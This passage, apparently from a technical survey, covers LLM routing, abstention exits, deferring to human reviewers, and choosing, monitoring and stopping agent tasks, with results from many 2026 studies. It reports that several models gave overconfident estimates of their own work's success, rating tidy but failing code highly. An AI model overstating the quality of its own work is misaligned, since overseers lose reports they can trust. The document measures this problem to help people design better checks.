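In most later evaluations, routers add little accuracy. *The Routing Plateau* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 routing methods on five benchmarks. The top five, which included a simple nearest-neighbour router, differed by 0.22 points on average. Even the best configurations were 10.6 to 29.4 points below the oracle. Two leading routers could choose different models for up to 70% of questions and still have almost the same accuracy, because the questions that only one of them got right were split about evenly between the two.

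An oracle's accuracy can overstate what a router could achieve, because it includes lucky guesses. If 20 models guess at random on a four-option question, there is a 99.7% chance that at least one is right, but no router could predict which. Lu and colleagues checked for this by sampling each model ten times and counting it as correct only if most samples were. The oracle's accuracy on one benchmark fell only from 82.7% to 81.7%, so lucky samples explain little of the gap there. This check wouldn't catch a model that picks the same option every time for no good reason.

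More training didn't help much either. Lu and colleagues increased the training data from about 23,000 questions to 302,000, used a larger network to process the questions and trained that network for routing. Together these changes raised accuracy by an average of 1.24 points. The researchers suggest giving routers evidence from a model's attempt, such as the beginning of its answer, which would make a router more like a cascade. Routers could also use evidence from activations, and Lugoloobi and colleagues report savings of up to 70% from routing guided by their probes.

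Routers may lose even their small advantage on unfamiliar questions. *Embedding Geometry Shapes LLM Routing* (2026) found that, ignoring cost, none of the routers it compared beat the best single model on data unlike the training set. In *Task- and Session-Level Model Routing*, Kumar and Saminathan (2026) tested four open-source routers on 290 tasks, including web browsing and customer service. Three of the four sent nearly every task to the same tier of models. A rule that always chose the middle tier matched the leading router on three benchmarks and came within 0.003 of it on the fourth. The researchers chose some of the routers' settings themselves and limit their conclusions to those settings.

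Feng and colleagues reached a more favourable conclusion. The learned routers in their tests scored 14.6% higher, in relative terms, than the best single model. They explain that the largest model was expensive but mediocre, and often failed on questions that cheaper models got right. Their benchmark also includes images and video, which only some of the models can process. Routing should help more when models have such different abilities, so this result doesn't necessarily conflict with the others.

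Agarwal and colleagues' tool-calling router falls between these results. It answered 78.3% of requests correctly, against 75.6% for the best single model, and cost 59% less. On a benchmark kept out of training, it still saved a lot of money but was no more accurate than a nearest-neighbour router. A company with good records of its own requests can reasonably expect a router to cut its costs, but shouldn't count on one to find the right model for an unusually hard request.

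### When every model would fail

Some requests are beyond all the available models. In Agarwal and colleagues' main test, all eight models failed on 14.3% of requests. Their individual error rates imply that the figure would have been only about 0.01% if their failures had been independent, but the models tended to fail on the same requests. Adding more models to a router is therefore a poor substitute for a way to decline requests.

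The routing rule can include a "none of these" exit, but only if wrong answers count against the system. In the earlier example, the small model had a value of 0.03 on the plant question, which is still higher than the value of 0 from giving no answer. If each wrong answer costs as much as a right one is worth, the value of using model $m$ becomes

$$\hat{p}_m - (1 - \hat{p}_m) - \lambda c_m$$

On the plant question this is −0.92 for the small model and −0.90 for the large one, so declining is better than calling either. With these costs, the router should decline whenever the small model's chance of success is below 51% and the large model's is below 60%. This is Chow's rule again, with the price of the call added.

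Most routing benchmarks don't reward a router for declining a question. In Lu and colleagues' tests, a router must choose a model from the list, and its score is the share of questions that model gets right. A question that every model gets wrong lowers all the routers' scores equally, so it doesn't affect their ranking. In their tests of small models, Li and colleagues left out datasets on which every model did badly, because these wouldn't help to compare routers. That is sensible for measuring how well routers choose between models, but it hides how often they send a model a request that none of the models can handle.

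Agarwal and colleagues tested a router that doesn't have to choose a model. It estimates each of eight models' chance of success, then combines the estimates into the probability that all of them will fail. If that probability is above a threshold, the router returns the request to the agent, which can ask the user for more information or try the most expensive model anyway.

The exit caught 56.9% of the requests that no model could handle and turned away only 1.0% of the others. About 14% of the requests that the router sent to a model got a wrong answer, compared with 22% of all requests in a version without the exit. None of the comparison routers could decline a request.

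On the benchmark kept out of training, however, the exit caught only 2.8% of the impossible requests, though it also rarely rejected a good one. Agarwal and colleagues recommend recalibrating it with a small set of checked examples from each new kind of work.

This kind of exit also doesn't cover every case where declining would be wise. Sometimes one model can do a task but the router fails to select that model. Agarwal and colleagues' router misrouted 62.7% of the requests that only one of its eight models got right. An operator worried about wrong answers should therefore base the exit on the chance that the chosen model will fail, even if another model might succeed.

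Training an exit requires accurate grading, because a faulty checker can make a possible request look impossible. When Agarwal and colleagues applied a standard checker to GPT-5.3-chat's tool calls across five datasets, it marked 35% correct. Their improved checker, which accepted harmless differences such as the order of items in a list, marked 86% of the same calls correct. *Unsolvability Ceiling in Multi-LLM Routing* found that language models used as graders also diverged systematically from the answer keys on knowledge tests, and it warns against using their verdicts as the only evidence of which models succeed.

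Services that route requests to specialists, such as separate assistants for billing and travel, need an exit for requests that suit none of them. *ADAPT* (2026) adjusts the threshold for this exit as the number of specialists changes. If an off-topic request has an independent 2% chance of looking like a match for each specialist, it has a 10% chance of matching at least one of five specialists but a 64% chance with fifty. A threshold that worked for five will therefore let through far more off-topic requests with fifty. Like other scope gates, this exit doesn't catch requests that are on topic but too hard. People can also craft inputs to mislead a router, whether or not it has an exit.

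### Passing requests to people

When a router abstains, the request often goes to a person. Chow's rule gives abstention a fixed penalty, which makes sense if the person always answers correctly. But human reviewers also make mistakes, and they may handle some requests well and others poorly.

*Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2018) studied how to train a model that takes this into account, an approach called learning to defer. Training counts the model's mistakes on the cases it decides and the person's mistakes on the cases it passes on. The model can then learn to keep difficult cases that the person would also get wrong, and to defer easier ones where the person has better information. In experiments with simulated decision-makers, this could improve both the accuracy and the fairness of the combined system, even when the decision-makers were biased.

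Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, let a classifier defer to a person by adding "defer" to its list of possible labels. For each training example, they raise the score of the right label, and also raise the score of "defer" if the person got that example right. They prove that, with enough data and a flexible enough model, minimizing their training loss leads to the best possible rule, which is to defer when the person is more likely than the model to be right.

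If reviews cost money, the person also has to be sufficiently better than the model. Let $p$ be the model's chance of being right and $q$ the reviewer's. With a cost of $W$ per error and $A$ per review, deferring is cheaper when

$$(q - p)\,W > A$$

If an error costs \$50 and a review costs \$5, review is worthwhile only when the reviewer's chance of being right is more than ten percentage points higher than the model's. A perfect reviewer has $q = 1$, which gives the earlier threshold of 90% for the model's confidence.

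Reviewers' time may be scarcer than money. Take the earlier company with 1,000 requests, and suppose its staff can review only 100 of them.

| Requests | Model right | Reviewer right | Right answers gained by 100 reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 easy | 95% | 98% | 3 |
| 300 medium | 70% | 95% | 25 |
| 100 hard | 30% | 40% | 10 |

A system that sends the least confident answers to people would use all 100 reviews on the hard requests and gain ten right answers. Using the reviews on medium requests instead would gain 25. The company would still need another way to handle the hard requests, because neither the model nor the reviewers can answer them reliably. It might have to tell those customers that it can't help.

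A fixed confidence threshold also doesn't limit how many requests reach reviewers. If a new product brings in unusual questions, the queue may grow faster than reviewers can clear it, and when hurried they may do worse than their past results suggest. Ranking requests by expected gain from review and sending only as many as reviewers can handle avoids this. But estimating that gain requires past cases that reviewers and the model answered independently, and most organizations have few of them.

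The Swedish MASAI trial, reported by Lång, Josefsson and colleagues in 2023, tested routing in actual breast screening. It randomly assigned 80,033 women to one of two ways of reading their mammograms. In the standard procedure, two radiologists read each examination. In the other group, software gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. Those that scored 10 generally went to two radiologists, and the rest went to one.

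In the group with the software, radiologists did 44% fewer readings and doctors found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.1 under the standard procedure. The software also marked suspicious areas on some images, so the trial doesn't show how much of the improvement came from assigning the readings differently. The procedure was more cautious than most routers for language models, because a radiologist still read every examination.

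## Deciding which tasks an agent should attempt

An agent that takes on the wrong task usually does more damage than a chatbot that gives a wrong answer. It may work for hours on something it can't do, change files or send messages, and deliver results that take a person a long time to check. It may also fail after doing most of the task correctly. The software that gives an agent tasks and handles the results therefore has to decide which tasks to start, when to stop one, and what to keep from a failed attempt.

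### Fifty steps at 98%

Suppose a task takes 50 steps, the agent has a 98% chance of getting each one right, and any mistake ruins the result. If the steps are independent, the chance of success is

$$0.98^{50} \approx 0.36$$

At 99% per step, the chance of finishing would be 61%, and raising it to 90% would require about 99.8% per step. An agent that rarely fails short tasks can therefore fail most long ones.

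The steps in a real task are not independent. An agent can repair its own mistakes, for example by running tests after it edits a program. If it caught half its errors before they did harm, a 98% success rate per step would work like 99%. Mistakes can also cause more mistakes. An agent that misunderstands the request at step 3 may carry out the remaining 47 steps perfectly and still deliver the wrong thing. Wang, Lyu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart* that failed runs of coding agents tend to be longer than successful ones and often repeat work already done.

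Tasks also differ far more in difficulty than the simple calculation implies. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) includes two collections of runs in which a model tried each of 500 tasks ten times. Only 41% of the tasks in one collection and 35% in the other had both successes and failures. If every attempt had an independent 36% chance of success, about 99% of tasks would have had both. On most tasks, the model either succeeded all ten times or failed all ten times, so a good choice of tasks could prevent many failures.

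An agent that fails late in a run wastes a disproportionate amount of computation, because it may reread its whole history at each step. If every step adds the same amount of text, the agent reads about three times as much in the second half of a 50-step run as in the first.

### Four places for a check

A pipeline can check a task at four points, which differ in what evidence is available and what a correct decision to stop can still save.

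| Check | Evidence available | What stopping can save |
|---|---|---|
| Intake | The request, the files it concerns, and results on similar tasks | The whole cost of the attempt, and any damage it would do |
| Planning | The other tasks waiting, and the budget they share | Money and time that other tasks could use better |
| Mid-run | The agent's actions so far and their results | The remaining steps |
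| After completion | The finished work, and any tests of it | The harm from using bad work, but none of the cost of producing it |

As an agent works on a task, the evidence of whether it can do the task well improves, but stopping saves less. Checking after completion is too late for an action that nobody can reverse, such as sending a payment.

### Forecasts before, during and after the work

Kaddour and colleagues tried three of these checks on the same 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a set of software problems whose solutions change 107 lines in four files on average. They tested GPT-5.2-Codex, whose overconfident reviews of its own software work were part of this comparison, as well as Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. In each case, one agent did the work, and other agents running on the same model estimated its chance of success.

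Before the work began, the estimating agent could read the code but couldn't run or change it. During the work, it saw the run after 25%, 50% and 75% of the steps. Afterwards, it saw the finished change but no test results. In one version of the final review, the agent was instructed to look for bugs before giving an estimate.

| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
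| Actual success rate | 35% | 22% | 27% |
| Average forecast before the work | 70% | 99% | 64% |
| Average estimate in an ordinary review | 73% | 77% | 61% |
| Average estimate in a bug-finding review | 61% | 62% | 47% |
| AUROC before the work | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| AUROC in an ordinary review | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| AUROC in a bug-finding review | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.64 |

All three models were overconfident at every stage in the table. Forecasts made before the work separated successes from failures slightly better than ordinary reviews after it, although the reviewers had more information. The estimates are imprecise because there were only 100 tasks. For GPT-5.2-Codex, the 95% confidence interval for AUROC was 0.50 to 0.75 before the work and 0.46 to 0.70 after it. For Claude, the intervals were 0.49 to 0.78 and 0.42 to 0.67. None of the three differences is statistically significant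 by itself, but all of them favor the forecasts.

Kaddour and colleagues suggest that plausible-looking code reassures a reviewer. For a task to add a dark-mode option to a web browser, the model estimated a 45% chance of success before the work because it was unsure of the exact name of an internal setting. After seeing a tidy solution that in fact failed, it estimated 82%.

Asking the models to look for bugs improved calibration in all three. For GPT-5.2-Codex, the average calibration error fell from 0.42 to 0.30, but only because the model lowered its estimates by about the same amount for good and bad work. A statistical correction does that better and costs almost nothing. The other two models lowered their estimates more for bad work than for good work, Gemini by 18 points compared with 5 and Claude by 16 compared with 8. They may have learned something new from looking for bugs, though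 neither difference is statistically significant. Looking for bugs also more than doubled the cost of a review, from \$0.23 to \$0.52 per task.

Claude's average estimate of its chance of success fell from 58% a quarter of the way through a run to 17% at three quarters, which was below its actual success rate. Its confidence fell about as much on tasks it went on to solve as on tasks it failed. In Barkan and colleagues' tests, the Claude Sonnet models instead grew more confident as they worked. A change in an agent's confidence is therefore not yet a good reason to stop the run.

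### What a weak gate achieves

Suppose an agent succeeds on 30 of 100 tasks, and a reviewer accepts 80% of the successes and 60% of the failures. A reviewer that only accepts or rejects at these rates has an AUROC of 0.60, similar to the better results in the table. It accepts 24 successes and 42 failures, so the share of accepted work that is good is

$$\frac{24}{24 + 42} \approx 36\%$$

Without review, 30% of the accepted work would be good. The reviewer also rejects six good results. For at least 90% of the accepted work to be good, it could accept no more than two of the 70 failures.

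The same gate is more useful before the agent starts work. If a forecast picked the same 66 tasks at that point, the agent would need 2.75 runs per success instead of 3.3. The operator would still miss six tasks the agent would have completed successfully, and would still have to check the results. A weak forecast can therefore save money on attempts, but it is a poor basis for deciding whether finished work is fit to use.

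A second gate with the same rates would raise the share of good work to 43% if its mistakes were independent of the first gate's, but two copies of one model probably miss many of the same problems. A good set of tests would help much more: if it passed 95% of successes and 5% of failures, 89% of the accepted work would be good.

Kaddour and colleagues propose choosing tasks by forecasting success before the work starts, and deciding what to accept by reviewing the finished work for bugs. That division makes sense, but models tell success from failure so poorly that the final decision still needs tests or a person wherever mistakes would be serious.

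### Choosing from a queue

An agent with a backlog of tasks also has to compare them, because time spent on one can't be spent on the others. *TRIAGE* (Al Nazi and Roy Dipta, 2026) tested whether models can plan for this. Each model was given pools of about 30 problems from competition mathematics, graduate science, programming or specialist knowledge. Before attempting any, it had to list the problems it would work on, in order, and allocate a number of tokens to each.

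The researchers had already recorded whether each model solved each problem and how many tokens it used. In the main test, the budget was half of what the model had used on the whole pool, so it couldn't attempt everything. They scored every plan in two ways:

- With *advisory* allocations, each problem uses the number of tokens it took in the recorded attempt, and only the total budget limits the plan.
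- With *binding* allocations, each problem uses up exactly what the plan assigned to it, and it counts as solved only if the recorded attempt was successful and fits within that amount.

If a problem took 6,000 tokens and the plan allowed 5,000, a binding allocation loses 5,000 tokens and earns nothing. The efficiency score compares the number of problems solved, $V$, with two reference points:

$$\eta = \frac{V - V_{\text{random}}}{V_{\text{oracle}} - V_{\text{random}}}$$

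Here $V_{\text{random}}$ is the average result of attempting the problems in random order, and $V_{\text{oracle}}$ is the best possible result with knowledge of every outcome and cost. Suppose random order solves 7 problems on average and the oracle solves 12. A plan that solves 8 has an efficiency of 0.2, and one that solves 4 has −0.6.

Across 20 models, ten of them tested both with and without extended reasoning, mean efficiency was 0.10 when allocations were advisory and −0.60 when they were binding. The models were only slightly better than random order at choosing and ordering problems, and very bad at predicting how many tokens each problem would need. Extended reasoning generally raised accuracy but improved planning only in some cases.

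Much of the loss came from how the models allocated their budgets. When Al Nazi and Roy Dipta kept each plan's problems and order but divided the budget equally among them, they recovered 57% of the gap between the advisory and binding scores. Giving each problem 20% more than its recorded use recovered 89%. The models also budgeted badly when they had already solved every problem in the pool. In 66 of 71 such pools, the binding score was below zero.

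The binding score is harsh because its random reference doesn't have to predict token use, so a plan can score below zero through bad budgeting alone. The recorded token counts are also fixed, whereas a model limited to 5,000 tokens might in practice find a shorter solution. The problems are exam and programming questions, so the results don't directly measure how an agent would manage a week of mixed work. They do suggest that an operator should set token limits from past use, or even divide the budget equally, before relying on a model's own budget.

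Al Nazi and Roy Dipta also replaced some of the science questions with unanswerable ones from AbstentionBench. Across the ten models tested with both standard settings and extended reasoning, the average share of unanswerable questions left out of their plans rose from 26% to 47% with extended reasoning, though the models still planned to attempt more than half. A measure that also counts wrongly skipped questions improved for all ten, so they weren't simply skipping more of everything.

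### Hard tasks and failing runs

Many researchers have tried to predict failure while an agent is working, but Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues show that the high scores they report may mostly reflect how hard the tasks are. These scores are often AUROCs between 0.85 and 0.94, which would otherwise seem high enough for deciding when to stop the agent.

In their example, an agent attempts two software tasks ten times each. It solves one task nine times and the other once. A predictor that uses no information from the runs, and gives every attempt at the harder task a higher risk score, has an AUROC of 0.90 over all 20 runs. Within either task its AUROC is 0.50, because all ten attempts have the same score. The predictor can help someone decide which task to start, but it can't identify the attempt that is going wrong.

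In the benchmarks studied, more than 99.93% of the pairs used to calculate the overall AUROC were runs of different tasks or by different models. Among runs of the same task by the same model, early predictions had an AUROC of 0.50 to 0.55. Predictions were better later in the run and for weaker agents. With a fixed token budget, stopping runs early became worthwhile only when the AUROC within a task reached roughly 0.84 to 0.93. Spending the budget on better-chosen tasks helped more than stopping runs early.

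It is also possible to choose tasks well without watching any runs. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues cite earlier work in which a program predicted whether an agent would succeed on new tasks from SWE-bench Verified before the agent started. Its predictions had an AUROC of 0.84, or 0.79 when it used only the problem description.

*StopLoss* (2026) describes a program that reads the step count and the agent's last three actions with their results, then stops the run if a score for likely failure passes a threshold. In its training data, every excerpt from a failed run has the label "abort", including excerpts from before anything went wrong. A program can do well on such labels by learning what hard tasks look like, even if nobody intended it to.

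### Stopping a run partway

A monitor that recognizes hard tasks can save money during a run, even if it can't tell a good attempt from a bad one. Wang and colleagues built a system in which a small language model monitors coding agents on SWE-bench Verified. The model reads the problem and the agent's last eight steps, and it can't stop a run before step 20. Its training included pairs of successful and failed runs of the same task, so that it would learn more than how hard a task is.

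With the threshold set to stop about 5% of the runs that would have succeeded, the monitor saved between 14.6% and 20.4% of tokens, depending on the agent. For Qwen3.6-27B, which solved about two thirds of the tasks, it saved 20.4% of tokens and lost about three successes per 100 tasks. A rule that used only the length of the run saved 11.4%, more than half as much, without reading the agent's work.

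The number of steps saved by stopping runs early depends heavily on the kind of task. *Divergent Paths* (2026) reports a predictor that stops a run when it predicts either success or failure with high confidence. It saved 20% and 16% of steps on two benchmarks, but its accuracy was close to chance on a third, where it rightly stopped fewer runs. Some of these savings came from stopping runs that it predicted would succeed, which is useful for someone who only wants to estimate an agent's success rate, but not for a customer who needs the work finished.

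A stopped run may contain useful progress. Wang and colleagues cite an analysis that classed 54.9% of failed runs as structurally close to a process known to work. Their system therefore starts a second attempt with the same model and a clean history, and the model can inspect, apply or ignore the unverified code changes from the first attempt.

This test used a looser threshold, which stopped about a quarter of the runs that would have succeeded. Restarting from nothing raised the share of solved tasks only from 66.6% to 66.8%. Since the stopped runs would have solved about 17 of every 100 tasks, the new attempts did little more than make up for that loss. Offering the new attempt the earlier changes raised the share to 71.8%. Written summaries of the first attempt worked badly because they tended to lead the new attempt into the same faulty reasoning.

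A model can also stop partway through a single chain of reasoning. Davidov, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Quit*, trained a probe to estimate, at every token, the probability $V_t$ that the final answer will be right. The model stops when

$$V_t < r$$

where $r$ is the value of the fallback, such as a person or a stronger model, on a scale where a right answer is worth 1. This amounts to applying Chow's rule at every token instead of once. Davidov and colleagues prove that, if the estimates are exact, this rule never does worse on average than always finishing.

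The tests used two small models and OlympiadBench, a set of competition problems. The table shows each method's accuracy on the 10% of problems left after it abstained on 90%.

| Model | Accuracy with no abstention | Best method using a fixed point | Checking at every token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3 | 16% | 34% | 64% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 43% | 75% | 91% |

Checking continuously worked much better than checking only at the start of the answer or at the 100th token, which supports the idea that success on hard problems partly depends on steps the model hasn't yet taken when it starts. But continuous checking is only worthwhile with a good fallback, because on 100 problems Phi-3 would give about six right answers under this rule, compared with 16 if it answered everything. Forecasts at the start also saved more computation, because they avoided the early part of the reasoning.

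Davidov and colleagues use one fallback value throughout, and they note that a nearly solved problem may be worth finishing even at moderate confidence. An agent's decision to continue should depend on the cost of the remaining work, not on the money already spent. Suppose a finished task is worth \$20, handing it to a person yields a net value of \$8, and a failed attempt does no harm. If the rest of the run will cost \$4, the agent should continue only when its chance of success, $p$, is above 60%, because $20p - 4$ must be greater than 8. If the rest will cost \$1, the threshold falls to 45%.

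### Choosing by measured success

An operator can record how often an agent succeeds at each type of task instead of relying on the agent's forecasts. OpenAI published such estimates for its own research staff in November 2026. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents succeeded without human help on an estimated 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but only 25% of those that involved writing the code that runs models and serves them to users.

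A simple rule turns such rates into decisions. If an attempt and its review cost $c$, a person's own work on the task costs $H$, and the person takes over whenever the agent fails, an attempt saves money when

$$pH > c$$

Suppose a person's work on a task would cost \$150, while an agent's attempt and its review cost \$30. The agent then saves money on average if its success rate is above 20%. It saves an average of \$88.50 per task at a 79% success rate and \$7.50 at 25%. If serving code takes longer to review, raising the cost of an attempt and its review to \$50, an attempt with a 25% chance of success loses \$12.50 on average. The rule assumes the review catches every failure, so undetected mistakes would raise the threshold.

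Success rates like these need careful reading. In OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026), an AI classifier judged whether tasks had succeeded, and the results left out uncertain cases. People had also intervened at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. A success rate that includes such help would be a bad guide to which tasks an agent can do alone.

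The share of two-to-four-hour tasks that OpenAI's agents completed without help rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (The Rundown AI, 2026) points out that better models and better choices about what to delegate could both explain the rise. If researchers stopped giving agents hopeless tasks, the rate would go up even with the same model.

A record also goes out of date if the operator acts on it too strictly. A team that saw a 25% success rate on serving code and stopped delegating it would never find out when a new model could do the work. The team could keep assigning a few such tasks, with full review. The sample can't be too small, because with 20 tasks a measured rate of 25% has a standard error of about ten percentage points.

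An average for a type of task can also hide large differences between tasks of that type, as the repeated software attempts show. The record is a good starting point for an intake check, which can then adjust it using a forecast for the individual task.

### After declining

When a check stops a task, the pipeline can request what is missing, split the task into parts, or hand it to someone else.

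Asking makes sense when the obstacle is missing information or permission. If a request doesn't say which database to update, a one-line answer will solve the problem where a better model wouldn't. Asking before work starts wastes the least effort, because the agent hasn't yet built anything on a wrong guess, but some questions can only come later. The Rundown AI describes a case at Anthropic in which Claude diagnosed a broken pipeline, repaired it and tested the repair, all of which others could check. Claude then asked an engineer to make the risky decision of whether to put the repair into use.

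Splitting helps when a task is too long but its parts are manageable. In the earlier 50-step task, where each step independently has a 98% chance of success, each ten-step part has an 82% chance. If a reliable test follows each part and the agent may retry it once, the chance of completing a part rises to about 97%, and the chance of completing all five is 84%. Retrying the whole task once would give only a 60% chance and take more steps on average, about 82 compared with 59. The benefit of splitting comes entirely from the tests, since without them the chance of completing all five parts is still 36%.

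Splitting a task can also show that only one part is beyond the agent, so a person can do that part and leave the rest to the agent. Splitting doesn't help if the agent has misunderstood the whole task, because every part may pass its test while the combined result is useless.

If neither asking nor splitting is enough, the pipeline should pass the task to a stronger model or a person, whichever offers the better chance of success for its cost. An agent that has already started should first undo any half-finished change that could do damage, such as a partial database update. It should then pass on the original request, its changes so far and any test results. Wang and colleagues' experiment suggests labelling those changes as unverified and letting the next worker ignore them. Explaining why the first attempt seemed right could do more harm than good, because a convincing account of a wrong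 approach can mislead the next model, and probably a person too.
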